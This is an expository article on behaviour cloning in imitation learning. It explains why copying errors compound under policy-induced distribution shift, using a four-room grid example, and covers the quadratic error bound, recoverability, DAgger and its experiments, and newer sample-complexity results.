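# Behaviour cloning under distribution shift, and what hierarchical decomposition changes

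## What is behaviour cloning, and what shifts when a cloned policy acts?

Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a machine to act by copying an expert. A computer records what the expert observes and does at each moment of a task, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that predicts the action from the observation. The machine then uses this rule to act on its own. BC doesn't need the expert after the recording ends. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that uses examples of good behaviour instead of a reward signal.

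A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that small mistakes lead the cloned policy into situations the recordings never covered, where it has no good basis for acting. One proposed remedy divides the task into sub-goals, such as reaching the next room, and trains separate policies to choose them and to reach them. Much of the evidence on that remedy comes from small simulated mazes, so a maze is a good example for defining the terms.

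### A building with four rooms

In this example, a building has four square rooms arranged two by two on a grid, each five cells by five. Walls one cell thick separate the rooms, and each of the four walls has one door cell, so an agent can stand in 104 cells. The agent starts in the north-west corner of the building and has to reach a charger in the south-east corner.

The *state* is the information that determines what can happen next, here the cell that the agent occupies. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. A *policy*, written $\pi$, maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. The *expert*, $\pi^*$, is the policy that the learner should copy. It may be a person with a joystick, a hand-written controller or another trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).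 The expert in this building always reaches the charger in twenty moves, by going east through the first door and then south through the next. A *demonstration* is a recording of one such crossing as a list of states and actions. An *episode* is one attempt by the expert or the learner, and the *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps in it. Here $T$ is 40, so that a slow crossing has time to finish.

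That leaves the score. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give every step a *cost* between 0 and 1 and add up the expected costs:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_1+c_2+\dots+c_T\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$, and the subscript on the expectation means that $\pi$ chooses every action. Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of states that $\pi$ visits, averaged over the steps of an episode, and let $d_{\pi^*}$ be the corresponding distribution for the expert. In the building, each step that begins off the charger has a cost of 1. The expert's total cost is 20, and the total for a policy that never arrives is 40. When nobody can write down the true cost of a task, researchers often assign a cost of 1 to each action that differs from the expert's.

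### What the training minimises

BC treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset. States are the inputs, expert actions are the labels, and the learner is an ordinary classifier:

$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

$\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can represent, and the loss $\ell$ measures disagreement with the expert in state $s$. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, the expectation is the *per-step error* $\varepsilon$, the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert on a state drawn from the expert's visits.

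Counting errors gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so programmers usually minimise a smoother quantity. Santana derives it from maximum likelihood. Break all the demonstrations into $M$ separate state–action pairs and minimise

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln \pi(a_j\mid s_j)$$

which is the cross-entropy loss familiar from image classification. It is large when the policy gives a low probability to what the expert did. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, squared error does the same job.

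Neither formula includes the charger, the doors or the cost, or accounts for how much of the building the data cover. A hundred recordings of the same crossing yield 2,000 pairs but label only twenty cells. In the remaining 83 cells, not counting the charger, the policy's output is whatever the network produces by extrapolation.

### Why the test inputs change

The usual guarantees of supervised learning assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. A spam filter roughly satisfies this assumption because its classification of one email has little effect on which email arrives next. A policy's action, however, helps determine the next state, which is the policy's next input. Ross and colleagues therefore write the quantity to minimise as $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$, the expected loss over the states the learner itself visits. The BC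 objective differs only in averaging over the states the expert visited. Minimising the learner's expected loss directly is hard because $d_\pi$ changes whenever $\pi$ does and, when the dynamics are unknown, can be sampled only by running the policy.

Suppose a network gives the expert's action a probability of 97% in every cell along the route, and the agent samples its moves from those probabilities. Then $\varepsilon$ is 3%, which would be respectable for a classifier, but the chance of twenty correct moves in a row is only $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. In nearly half of all episodes, the agent makes at least one wrong move, and many of those moves put it on a cell with no label, where $\varepsilon$ no longer describes its behaviour. It may drift back to the route or push against a wall until the episode ends. In the worst case, the performance gap between the agent and the expert grows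 with the square of the horizon. The standard remedy is DAgger, an interactive method in which the expert labels the states that the learner visits.

The argument needs a source of error. A lookup table that copied the twenty labels exactly would never leave the route in a building where every move succeeds. Santana lists the usual reasons real learners stray: a network too limited to represent the expert, too few demonstrations, randomness in the environment, noisy sensors, and experts who hesitate or overshoot.

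Sometimes a policy's action feeds directly into its next input. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car whose inputs include its previous action. In the recordings, braking nearly always follows braking, so repeating the last action predicts the human driver very well. On the road, one mistaken touch of the brake makes the car likely to brake again. Other researchers had attributed this failure to confusion between causes and correlates. The paper treats it as another case of the same shift in inputs, and its argument is persuasive for the cases it examines, where the learner can observe every relevant variable.

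Held-out scores vary in how well they predict a policy's behaviour in practice. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, compared offline measures with real-world success across many versions of large robot policies. Validation loss, the training objective computed on held-out recordings, had no significant correlation with success, and in one example it rose while the robot was still improving. The distance between predicted and recorded actions on the held-out data tracked success better than any other offline measure they tried. Accuracy on the expert's states is therefore informative about a policy, but it is not a success rate.

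### The van that had never seen a mistake

The problem has been known for almost as long as the method has existed. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau (1989) trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through campus woodland at half a metre per second. No human driver supplied the data, and the training images included off-centre views because the image generator varied the van's position on the road. Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a human driver next, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of returning to the centre after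 a mistake.

The follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), switched to training on human driving. After about five minutes of training, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau created these examples with software that shifted each camera image sideways in quarter-metre steps, seven to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering label each time, which turned one example into fifteen.

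The equivalent in the four-room building would be to invent action labels for the cells on either side of the demonstrated route. This method requires knowing the right action in states that nobody visited. For the van, the right action could be worked out from road geometry, but many tasks have no comparable source of that knowledge.

### Two kinds of shift

Everything so far concerns *policy-induced shift*, the difference between the states the expert visited and those the learned policy visits because of its own actions. The building stays the same, but the agent turns downward one cell too early, misses the door, and ends up in a cell the expert never visited.

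*Environment shift* is a change in the task between training and test. Suppose the first door moves three cells south. The expert would now take a different route, so a policy can fail even if it has made no copying errors.

The two kinds of shift need different fixes. After a policy-induced shift, the expert's old labels are still correct, but there are too few of them, so labels for the cells beside the route would help. After the builder's visit, some old labels are wrong, because "move right" in the cell beside the former door now leads into a wall. More data from the old building cannot fix this. The policy would need the layout as input, and training on enough different layouts to learn to use it.

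The literature uses the term "covariate shift" inconsistently. Santana uses it for the mismatch that a learner's deviations help to create, while *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for a difference between the expert data and the environment where the learner acts. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the clearer term "policy-induced distribution shift".

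Experiments often mix the two as well. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) partly separates them. Song cloned a shortest-path planner in four simulated buildings, using 2,000 start–goal pairs in each. The resulting agent succeeded on about 96% of the training pairs, but its success fell both on new pairs in the same buildings and in 14 unseen buildings. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) solved 96.75% of the new pairs in the same buildings, so those pairs were not impossibly hard.

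The result on familiar pairs comes closest to isolating policy-induced shift, and there the damage was mild, even though the agent sampled its actions and so could wander. The results from new buildings are harder to interpret because an unfamiliar layout makes the policy err more often, and each error can take it to even less familiar places. The success rate combines both effects. To separate them, an experimenter could measure the policy's agreement with an expert in the new building, first on the states the expert would visit and then on the states the policy reaches. A drop in agreement on the expert's states would reflect the new layout, and any further drop on the policy's states would reflect policy-induced shift. This requires an expert who can label any state on demand.

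Environment shift can involve different kinds of change. *Before We Adapt* (2026), which studies next-state prediction models rather than policies, uses a four-room grid in which the experimenters can change a room's obstacles without moving the room, or move the room to new coordinates without changing its interior. "A new maze" can mean either change, and a network may cope with one and fail on the other.

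### Where cloning is used, and why anyone studies it on a grid

BC is now routine in robotics. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) call cloning from large demonstration datasets the "dominant paradigm" for general-purpose robot manipulation, with some training sets containing tens of thousands of hours. Allshire and colleagues released an open dataset of 3,553 hours of people remotely operating two-armed robots, in 134,806 episodes across 195 tasks. Control engineers also clone their own software. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes networks that imitate a slow optimising controller because the copy runs faster.

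Supervised fine-tuning of language models, which trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, is also BC, with text as the action. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats imitation learning as the main framework for understanding how such models learn. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies BC to agents that operate websites, where the student trains on pages its teacher reached and must then act on pages it reaches itself.

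Few robot builders rely on cloning alone. Xu and colleagues added a few hours of reinforcement learning to a cloned policy and raised its success rate on a difficult screw insertion from 20% to 65%. But measuring such gains on hardware is slow. Allshire and colleagues ran 50 trials per task for each design they compared, and Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

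A *grid world* avoids most of this expense. It is a simulated environment made of cells, such as the four-room building, with a few possible moves and a cost or reward for each step. Because the programmer knows the rules exactly, a computer can use dynamic programming to work backwards from the goal and find the best action in every cell. This provides an exact expert for any state and any arrangement of doors. The same method can also produce a deliberately flawed expert. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) computes the optimal policy for a grid where a simulated wind disturbs one move in five, then stops the solver early to obtain an imperfect demonstrator.

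The state space is also small, with only 104 cells, so a researcher can print the policy's action in each cell, mark every disagreement with the expert, and calculate $d_\pi$ exactly instead of estimating it from trial runs. Each run takes very little compute, so an experiment can cover hundreds of layouts and random seeds, enough to distinguish a real difference between two methods from chance.

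These conveniences limit what the results can show about robots. The agent in a simple grid knows exactly where it is, and its actions never partly fail, as a robot's can when it grips a door handle badly. The agent's mistakes also do little harm. A wrong move in the four-room building adds at most two steps to a competent agent's path, the wrong one and the one that undoes it, whereas a robot cannot undo dropping a glass.

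## Why can a small copying error grow with the square of the task's length?

A classifier with a 1% error rate makes about one mistake in a hundred separate predictions. A cloned policy with the same error rate can lose far more than one step in a hundred, because a single wrong move can start a long run of them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage, and the limit grows with the square of the horizon. Ross and colleagues restated the theorem a year later. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the per-step error on the states that the expert visits. Then

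$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The left side is the total cost when the policy acts on its own. The error rate on the right is measured on the expert's states, so a researcher can estimate it from held-out recordings without running the policy. The theorem then gives an upper bound on the total cost, though the bound is weak for long tasks.

### Up to the first mistake

We can see where the square comes from by following the learner only up to its first mistake. Suppose the expert and the learner start the same episode in two copies of the four-room building, with the same chance events in both, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Until the learner makes a mistake, the two make the same moves and occupy the same cells. The learner therefore makes its first mistake in a state the expert also visits, where $\varepsilon$ applies.

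Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in the state the expert occupies at step $t$. These $T$ probabilities have an average of $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with a probability of at most $\varepsilon_t$, and less if the learner may already have gone wrong. From step $t$ onwards $T-t+1$ steps remain, and each can cost the learner at most 1 more than it costs the expert. Multiplying the chance of a first mistake at each step by the steps that the learner can then lose gives

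$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon$$

The second inequality is loose because it treats every mistake as if it came on the first step. When mistakes are equally likely at every step, the middle sum is $\tfrac12T(T+1)\varepsilon$, roughly half the bound. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps where a mistake can happen, and the other from how long its consequences can last. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) advises treating $T$ as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the episode.

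The proof holds whatever the policy does after its first mistake. This requires assuming the worst case, because the recordings contain no evidence about the states that follow.

Suppose the worst does happen. The policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of the expert's route, never gets back, and pays 1 for every step from the mistake onwards, while the expert pays nothing. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and adding these chances over the episode gives the expected loss:

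$$T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, this comes to about 2.0 steps for $T=20$ and 37.2 steps for $T=100$, so the loss is nearly nineteen times as large for a task five times as long. If the policy instead corrected every mistake immediately, losing one step each time, the expected loss would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.2 steps for the short task and 1 step for the long one.

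At $T=100$, the bound is 100 steps, the whole episode, so it doesn't limit the possible loss. The loss grows quadratically while $T\varepsilon$ is well below 1 and most episodes still succeed. Once nearly every episode fails, the loss grows linearly at the maximum possible rate, with each extra step of horizon adding almost exactly one step of loss.

### Can the loss really be that large?

The upper bound is not pessimistic, in that on some tasks a cloned policy does lose an amount proportional to $T^2\varepsilon$. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Matti Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a program predicts a sequence of labels and uses each label as an input when it predicts the next. During training the previous label is always correct, but in use the program has only its own previous output.

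Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a set of lecture slides, works through a simple version. Every label is 0 or 1, and all the true labels in a sequence are the same, so the right rule is to repeat the previous label. The program follows that rule with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and slips with probability $\varepsilon$. After one slip, following the rule produces the wrong label again and again until another slip happens to flip the output back. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the output is wrong after $t$ predictions, starting from a correct label. Then

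$$q_t=(1-\varepsilon)\,q_{t-1}+\varepsilon\,(1-q_{t-1}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_t=\tfrac12\left(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\right)$$

Adding up $q_1$ to $q_T$ gives the expected number of mistakes, the formula that Ross and colleagues print in a footnote:

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

For $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is about 28.7 mistakes, compared with one in a hundred separate predictions. For small $\varepsilon$ it is close to $\tfrac12T(T+1)\varepsilon$, the same expression as in the proof. The learner can undo a mistake here only by making another. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, describes a button-pressing game where the same is true, and the expert, who made no mistakes, has never shown the learner how to recover.

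With $\varepsilon$ held at 0.01, the expected losses compare as follows.

| Task length $T$ | Each mistake undone at once | Kääriäinen's sequence | Mistakes never undone | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 75.9 | 114.3 | 400 |

Another example in Sokolov's slides reaches the full bound by concentrating all the error on the first step. The expert's first action leads to a good state, where the expert then stays. The learner gets that first action wrong with probability $T\varepsilon$ and agrees with the expert everywhere else on the expert's route, so its error averaged over the $T$ steps is exactly $\varepsilon$. But a wrong first action puts the learner in a state that no recording contains, where it keeps repeating the action that would have been right in the good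 state. It therefore gets all $T$ steps wrong with probability $T\varepsilon$, for an expected loss of $T^2\varepsilon$. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner gets the first action wrong in every episode and never succeeds, even though it agrees with the expert on 99% of the expert's states.

These are constructed tasks, and the theorem does not establish how common such tasks are. Later, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gave a less pessimistic bound, while *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gave cases where the error grows exponentially with the horizon.

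### Errors on the learner's own states

The second factor of $T$ can disappear if the error rate describes the states that the learner itself visits. Ross and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case. It uses the *recoverability* $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its own states, then

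$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

The proof hands control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be a hybrid in which the learner takes the first $t$ steps and the expert takes the rest. With $t=0$ the expert does everything, and with $t=T$ the learner does. The whole gap between them is therefore a sum of $T$ smaller gaps:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right]$$

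Each term compares two hybrids in which the learner acts before step $t$ and the expert acts after it. The hybrids differ only in who acts at step $t$, in a state the learner reached by itself. The gap is zero if the learner chooses the expert's action there, and at most $u$ otherwise. The chance of a disagreement, averaged over the steps, is $\varepsilon$, so the $T$ gaps add up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

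In the four-room building, $u$ is 2, one step for the wrong move and one to reverse it, and doubling the horizon would not change this. Suppose instead that the cells beside the expert's route contain lava, and an agent that steps into it stays there until time runs out. A perfect crossing has a cost of 20 and an episode that ends in lava has a cost of 40, so $u$ rises to 20, and it would be 380 with a horizon of 400. With lava, $u$ therefore grows with $T$, and $uT\varepsilon$ is hardly better than $T^2\varepsilon$. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, interpret recoverability as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake, and use a similar pair of toy problems, CLIFF and LOOP. In CLIFF, a single mistake traps the learner permanently. In LOOP, the learner can enter a state that the expert never demonstrated and keep making errors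 there.

BC's loss can grow with the square of the task's length even when $u$ is small. Spencer and colleagues give an example in which the expert can recover from any mistake in one step, yet a cloned policy can still lose an amount proportional to $T^2\varepsilon$. The building without lava works the same way. An expert dropped into any cell would walk straight to the charger, but a clone with no label for that cell may never reach it. Recoverability measures how much a mistake adds to the loss when an expert takes over afterwards, and in BC no expert takes over.

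The two bounds come from two ways of splitting the same total loss into steps, which Swamy and colleagues present together. The first follows the expert's route and measures the loss from the learner's choice at each step if the learner then carried on, which can be as much as $T$. The second follows the learner's route and measures the loss from its choice if the expert then took over, which is at most $u$. Recordings of the expert supply data only for the expert's route. Using the second bound, which is better, requires running the learner and finding out what the expert would have done in the places it reaches.

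### DAgger, step by step

An early method from Ross and Bagnell gathers labels on the learner's own states by training a separate policy for each step. In Bagnell's car example, a policy trained on the teacher's first decisions makes the first move, and then the teacher takes the wheel. The teacher's next decisions, made in the situations this policy produced, become the training data for the second policy, and so on. Each policy therefore faces the same kind of situation in use as in training. It can even learn to repair the mistakes of earlier policies by copying how the teacher repairs them. But a hundred-step task needs a hundred policies, trained in order, and the car cannot drive itself until the last one is ready.

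DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, produces a single policy for all steps. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings exactly as in BC.
2. The resulting policy acts on its own for several episodes, mistakes included.
3. The expert supplies the action that they would have taken in every state the policy visited. These labels go into the dataset but do not change the episode.
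4. The programmer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the programmer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the building, the first policy might turn downward one cell too early and end up below the door. The expert then labels those cells with the moves that lead back to the door, so the next policy has examples of recovering from that mistake. If it goes wrong somewhere else, the following round covers that place too. Keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting what it has learned. Ross and colleagues also allow the expert to take some of the moves in early rounds, because the first policies can wander into cells that a better policy will never visit.

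The guarantee comes from online learning, a branch of theory in which a learner commits to a policy in each round before it knows that round's loss. A learner has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. In DAgger, the loss in round $i$, written $e_i$, is the error of that round's policy on the states that the same policy visits. Call the average loss of the best policy in hindsight $\varepsilon_N$ and the remaining regret after $N$ rounds $\gamma_N$. If the learner acts without the expert's help in every round, then

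$$\min_i\, e_i\ \le\ \frac{e_1+e_2+\dots+e_N}{N}\ \le\ \varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$$

The first inequality holds because the best of $N$ policies is at least as good as their average. So at least one policy has a low error on the states it visits, as the bound with $u$ requires. Ross and colleagues conclude that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, some policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

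This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the proof assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited episodes in each round. With only a few episodes per round, the number of rounds the guarantee requires grows with $u^2T^2$. And $\varepsilon_N$ may be larger than BC's measured error, because one policy now has to match the expert in many more kinds of state. As Bagnell describes the result, either the supervised problem becomes too hard for the learner, or some policy emerges that matches the teacher with about $T\varepsilon$ error.

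### Racing karts, Mario and a check on the diagnosis

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated steering round a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. A linear controller set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled frames. BC did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

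Bagnell later reported three to four falls per lap for behaviour cloning and ruled out two other possible explanations. The controller had not overfitted, since its error on held-out frames was close to its training error. A linear controller was not too simple for the track either, since DAgger succeeded with one. The remaining explanation was that the learner saw different frames from those the expert saw.

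The Mario experiment illustrates this mechanism. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned Mario sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, a position absent from the recordings, and stayed there until time ran out. More demonstrations did not help. Policies trained with DAgger ran into the same obstacles, but they received expert labels for those situations and learned to jump free. By the end of training, they travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

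Ross and colleagues also tested handwriting recognition, a real task similar to Kääriäinen's sequence, in which the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue. A program that read each letter separately got 82% of them right. Training it with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6%, and training it with DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small, as one would expect when the previous guess is only a small part of the next input and doesn't affect the image of the next letter.

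These experiments are old and the learners were simple, but a recent robot study gives a cleaner version of the comparison. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The teacher was a simulated policy that knew the position of every object, while the student had to cope with its own arm blocking the camera. Both training methods received 26,373 labels, so the difference in their results has to come from which states the teacher labelled. The student succeeded in 66.7% of the simulated test scenes when trained with labels only on the teacher's states, and in 87.8% when trained with labels on states that the student had visited.

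### What the expert has to supply

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action on demand in any state, including states the expert would never have entered. This is routine for a planner inside a game but harder for a person. In the basic method, the learner drives while the computer only records the teacher's steering, so the teacher turns a wheel that has no effect. In versions where control passes back and forth, the system can oscillate, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching makes it difficult for people to give corrections at all. The learner also has to actually make its mistakes. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, but a real car can't be reset this way.

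Much of the later work tries to ask less of the expert. *When and What to Teach* (2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, lists several methods that drop DAgger's assumption of unlimited access to the expert. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which requests help only in unfamiliar states, where several trained copies of the policy disagree, or in risky ones, where the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. HG-DAgger lets a person decide when to take over from a struggling policy. One could also ask the expert for sub-goals instead of single moves.

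Swamy and colleagues prove that loss can also be kept to linear growth without new labels from the expert. A learner that can practise in the environment can keep its loss proportional to $T\varepsilon$ by matching the expert's behaviour over whole trajectories. However, their $\varepsilon$ is a different quantity, and they consider this kind of matching the harder learning problem.

Another weakness of DAgger, which more labels would not fix, is that it counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a learner driving along the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert always advises going straight on, which is very easy to copy, so a learner that only minimises disagreement could settle on driving off at once. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the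 learner drive up to a random moment, tries an action, and has the expert complete the episode. The training data then include the action's eventual cost, which reflects how bad it is to go over the edge. However, an expert may be able to handle a narrow cliff road that no policy available to the learner can. Judged by the expert's costs, that short, dangerous road looks better than a long, safe one, so the learner may take it and fall.

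On tasks like these, $u$ is close to $T$, so DAgger's guarantee loses its advantage. Spencer and colleagues give an example of a mistake that nobody can undo, where every method they consider, including DAgger, can lose an amount proportional to $T^2\varepsilon$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows more generally that, in the worst case, a learner that can question the expert has no advantage over one that only has the recordings.

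## Does the error always grow that way?

The quadratic law describes a worst case. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound limits how much worse than the expert a learner with a given error rate can do, but it doesn't determine how large that error rate will be. Ross and Bagnell's example of a task that reaches the bound assumes a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out that actual behaviour cloning (BC) needs only one recording to match the expert exactly on that task. A more useful question is how many recordings a learner needs, and how that number changes as the task gets longer.

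### Counting recordings instead of errors

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* answers this question for a finite set of states. The learner has $N$ recordings, each $T$ steps long, of a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The expert may act differently in the same state at steps 5 and 30, so the learner keeps a separate table for each step. BC copies every recorded action, so its policy can err at a given step only in states that no recording reached at that step.

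Suppose the expert occupies a certain state at step $t$ with probability $p$. The chance that all $N$ recordings miss this state and the next episode lands in it is $p(1-p)^N$, which never exceeds $1/(eN)$, where $e\approx2.718$. Adding this up over all $|S|$ states gives an error rate of at most $|S|/(eN)$. With that error rate, the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound limits the learner's extra cost to the order of

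$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

To keep this bound the same for a task twice as long, the learner needs four times as many recordings.

In the worst case, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. At each step, the learner has about a $|S|/N$ chance of being in a state without a label, so the probability that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is about $|S|t/N$. In the worst-case task, a mistake adds a loss of 1 at every later step, so the expected total loss grows with the square of the number of steps. Questioning the expert during $N$ practice episodes doesn't help, because some rare states remain unvisited. When the finished policy enters one of them, it has no information about the expert's action or about where any action leads.

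Mistakes in that task are permanent. If the expert can recover from a mistake with little extra loss, so that the recoverability $u$ is small, interactive learners beat the quadratic rate in this tabular setting.

Knowing the rules of the environment helps too. A learner that knows where each action leads can plan a way back after a mistake, as a driver who has left the road can work out how to rejoin it. One such method copies the expert wherever a label exists, and elsewhere chooses actions so that it visits each state as often as the expert does. The gap between its performance and the expert's grows with $T^{3/2}$, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can make this gap grow more slowly in general when there are three or more states.

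### One policy for every step

Almost nobody trains a separate policy for each step. A neural network normally uses the same weights throughout an episode, and Foster and colleagues show that sharing weights this way can remove a factor of $T$. Their proof counts bad episodes instead of bad steps.

Let $q$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode, and let $R$ be the most by which the total cost can vary between episodes. The learner loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement, so its extra cost is at most $Rq$. The value of $q$ is the same whichever policy is acting, because an episode without a disagreement is equally likely under both. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate $q$, even though the learner visits different states after a mistake.

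To see how small $q$ becomes, suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies that includes the expert's, and picks one that fits every recording. A policy that goes wrong in a fraction $q$ of episodes fits all $N$ recordings with probability $(1-q)^N$, which is at most $e^{-qN}$. The chance that any policy at least this bad passes the test is then at most $|\Pi|e^{-qN}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

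$$q\le\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le R\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The horizon does not appear in this bound. Foster and colleagues prove almost the same bound, with an extra factor of 8, for the logarithmic loss, the cross-entropy loss that most programmers already use. Their version also covers policies that choose actions at random, and it still holds when the optimiser is slightly imperfect. If the loss is instead a plain count of errors, a small optimisation error can bring back the factor of $T$.

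The quantity $\ln|\Pi|$ measures how much the recordings have to settle. In the four-room building, a single table with four possible moves in each of 104 cells gives $\ln|\Pi|\approx144$. With 1,000 recordings and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on $q$ is about 15%. Separate tables for each of the 40 steps raise $\ln|\Pi|$ to about 5,770, and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. (Both figures are very pessimistic for an expert who always walks the same route, since one recording then shows everything.)

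The error also depends on whether $R$ grows with the length of the task. If the agent is scored only on whether it reaches the charger, $R$ is 1 at any horizon. If it can lose up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $T$. This gives four cases, shown here without constants, where $\Pi_t$ is the set of policies available at a single step.

| | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
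| Total cost varies by at most $R$ | $R\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ | $TR\ln\lvert\Pi_t\rvert/N$ |
| Each step can cost up to 1, so $R=T$ | $T\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ | $T^2\ln\lvert\Pi_t\rvert/N$ |

The error grows quadratically only in the bottom right-hand cell. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* studied that case, so the two results agree. The older analysis also gave quadratic growth in the bottom left-hand cell because it combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. It first bounded $\varepsilon$ by roughly $\ln|\Pi|/N$, which is accurate when the mistakes fill a few episodes, and then multiplied by $T^2$, which is accurate when the mistakes are scattered one to an episode.

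### Does asking the expert still help?

These results weaken the theoretical case for DAgger. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where every learner has an extra cost of order $T/N$, even if it can question the expert and $u$ is only 1. They also find cases where interaction helps, such as when the expert's first move is complicated and hard to copy but the move that corrects any first mistake is simple. A learner that practises can then skip the first move and learn the correction.

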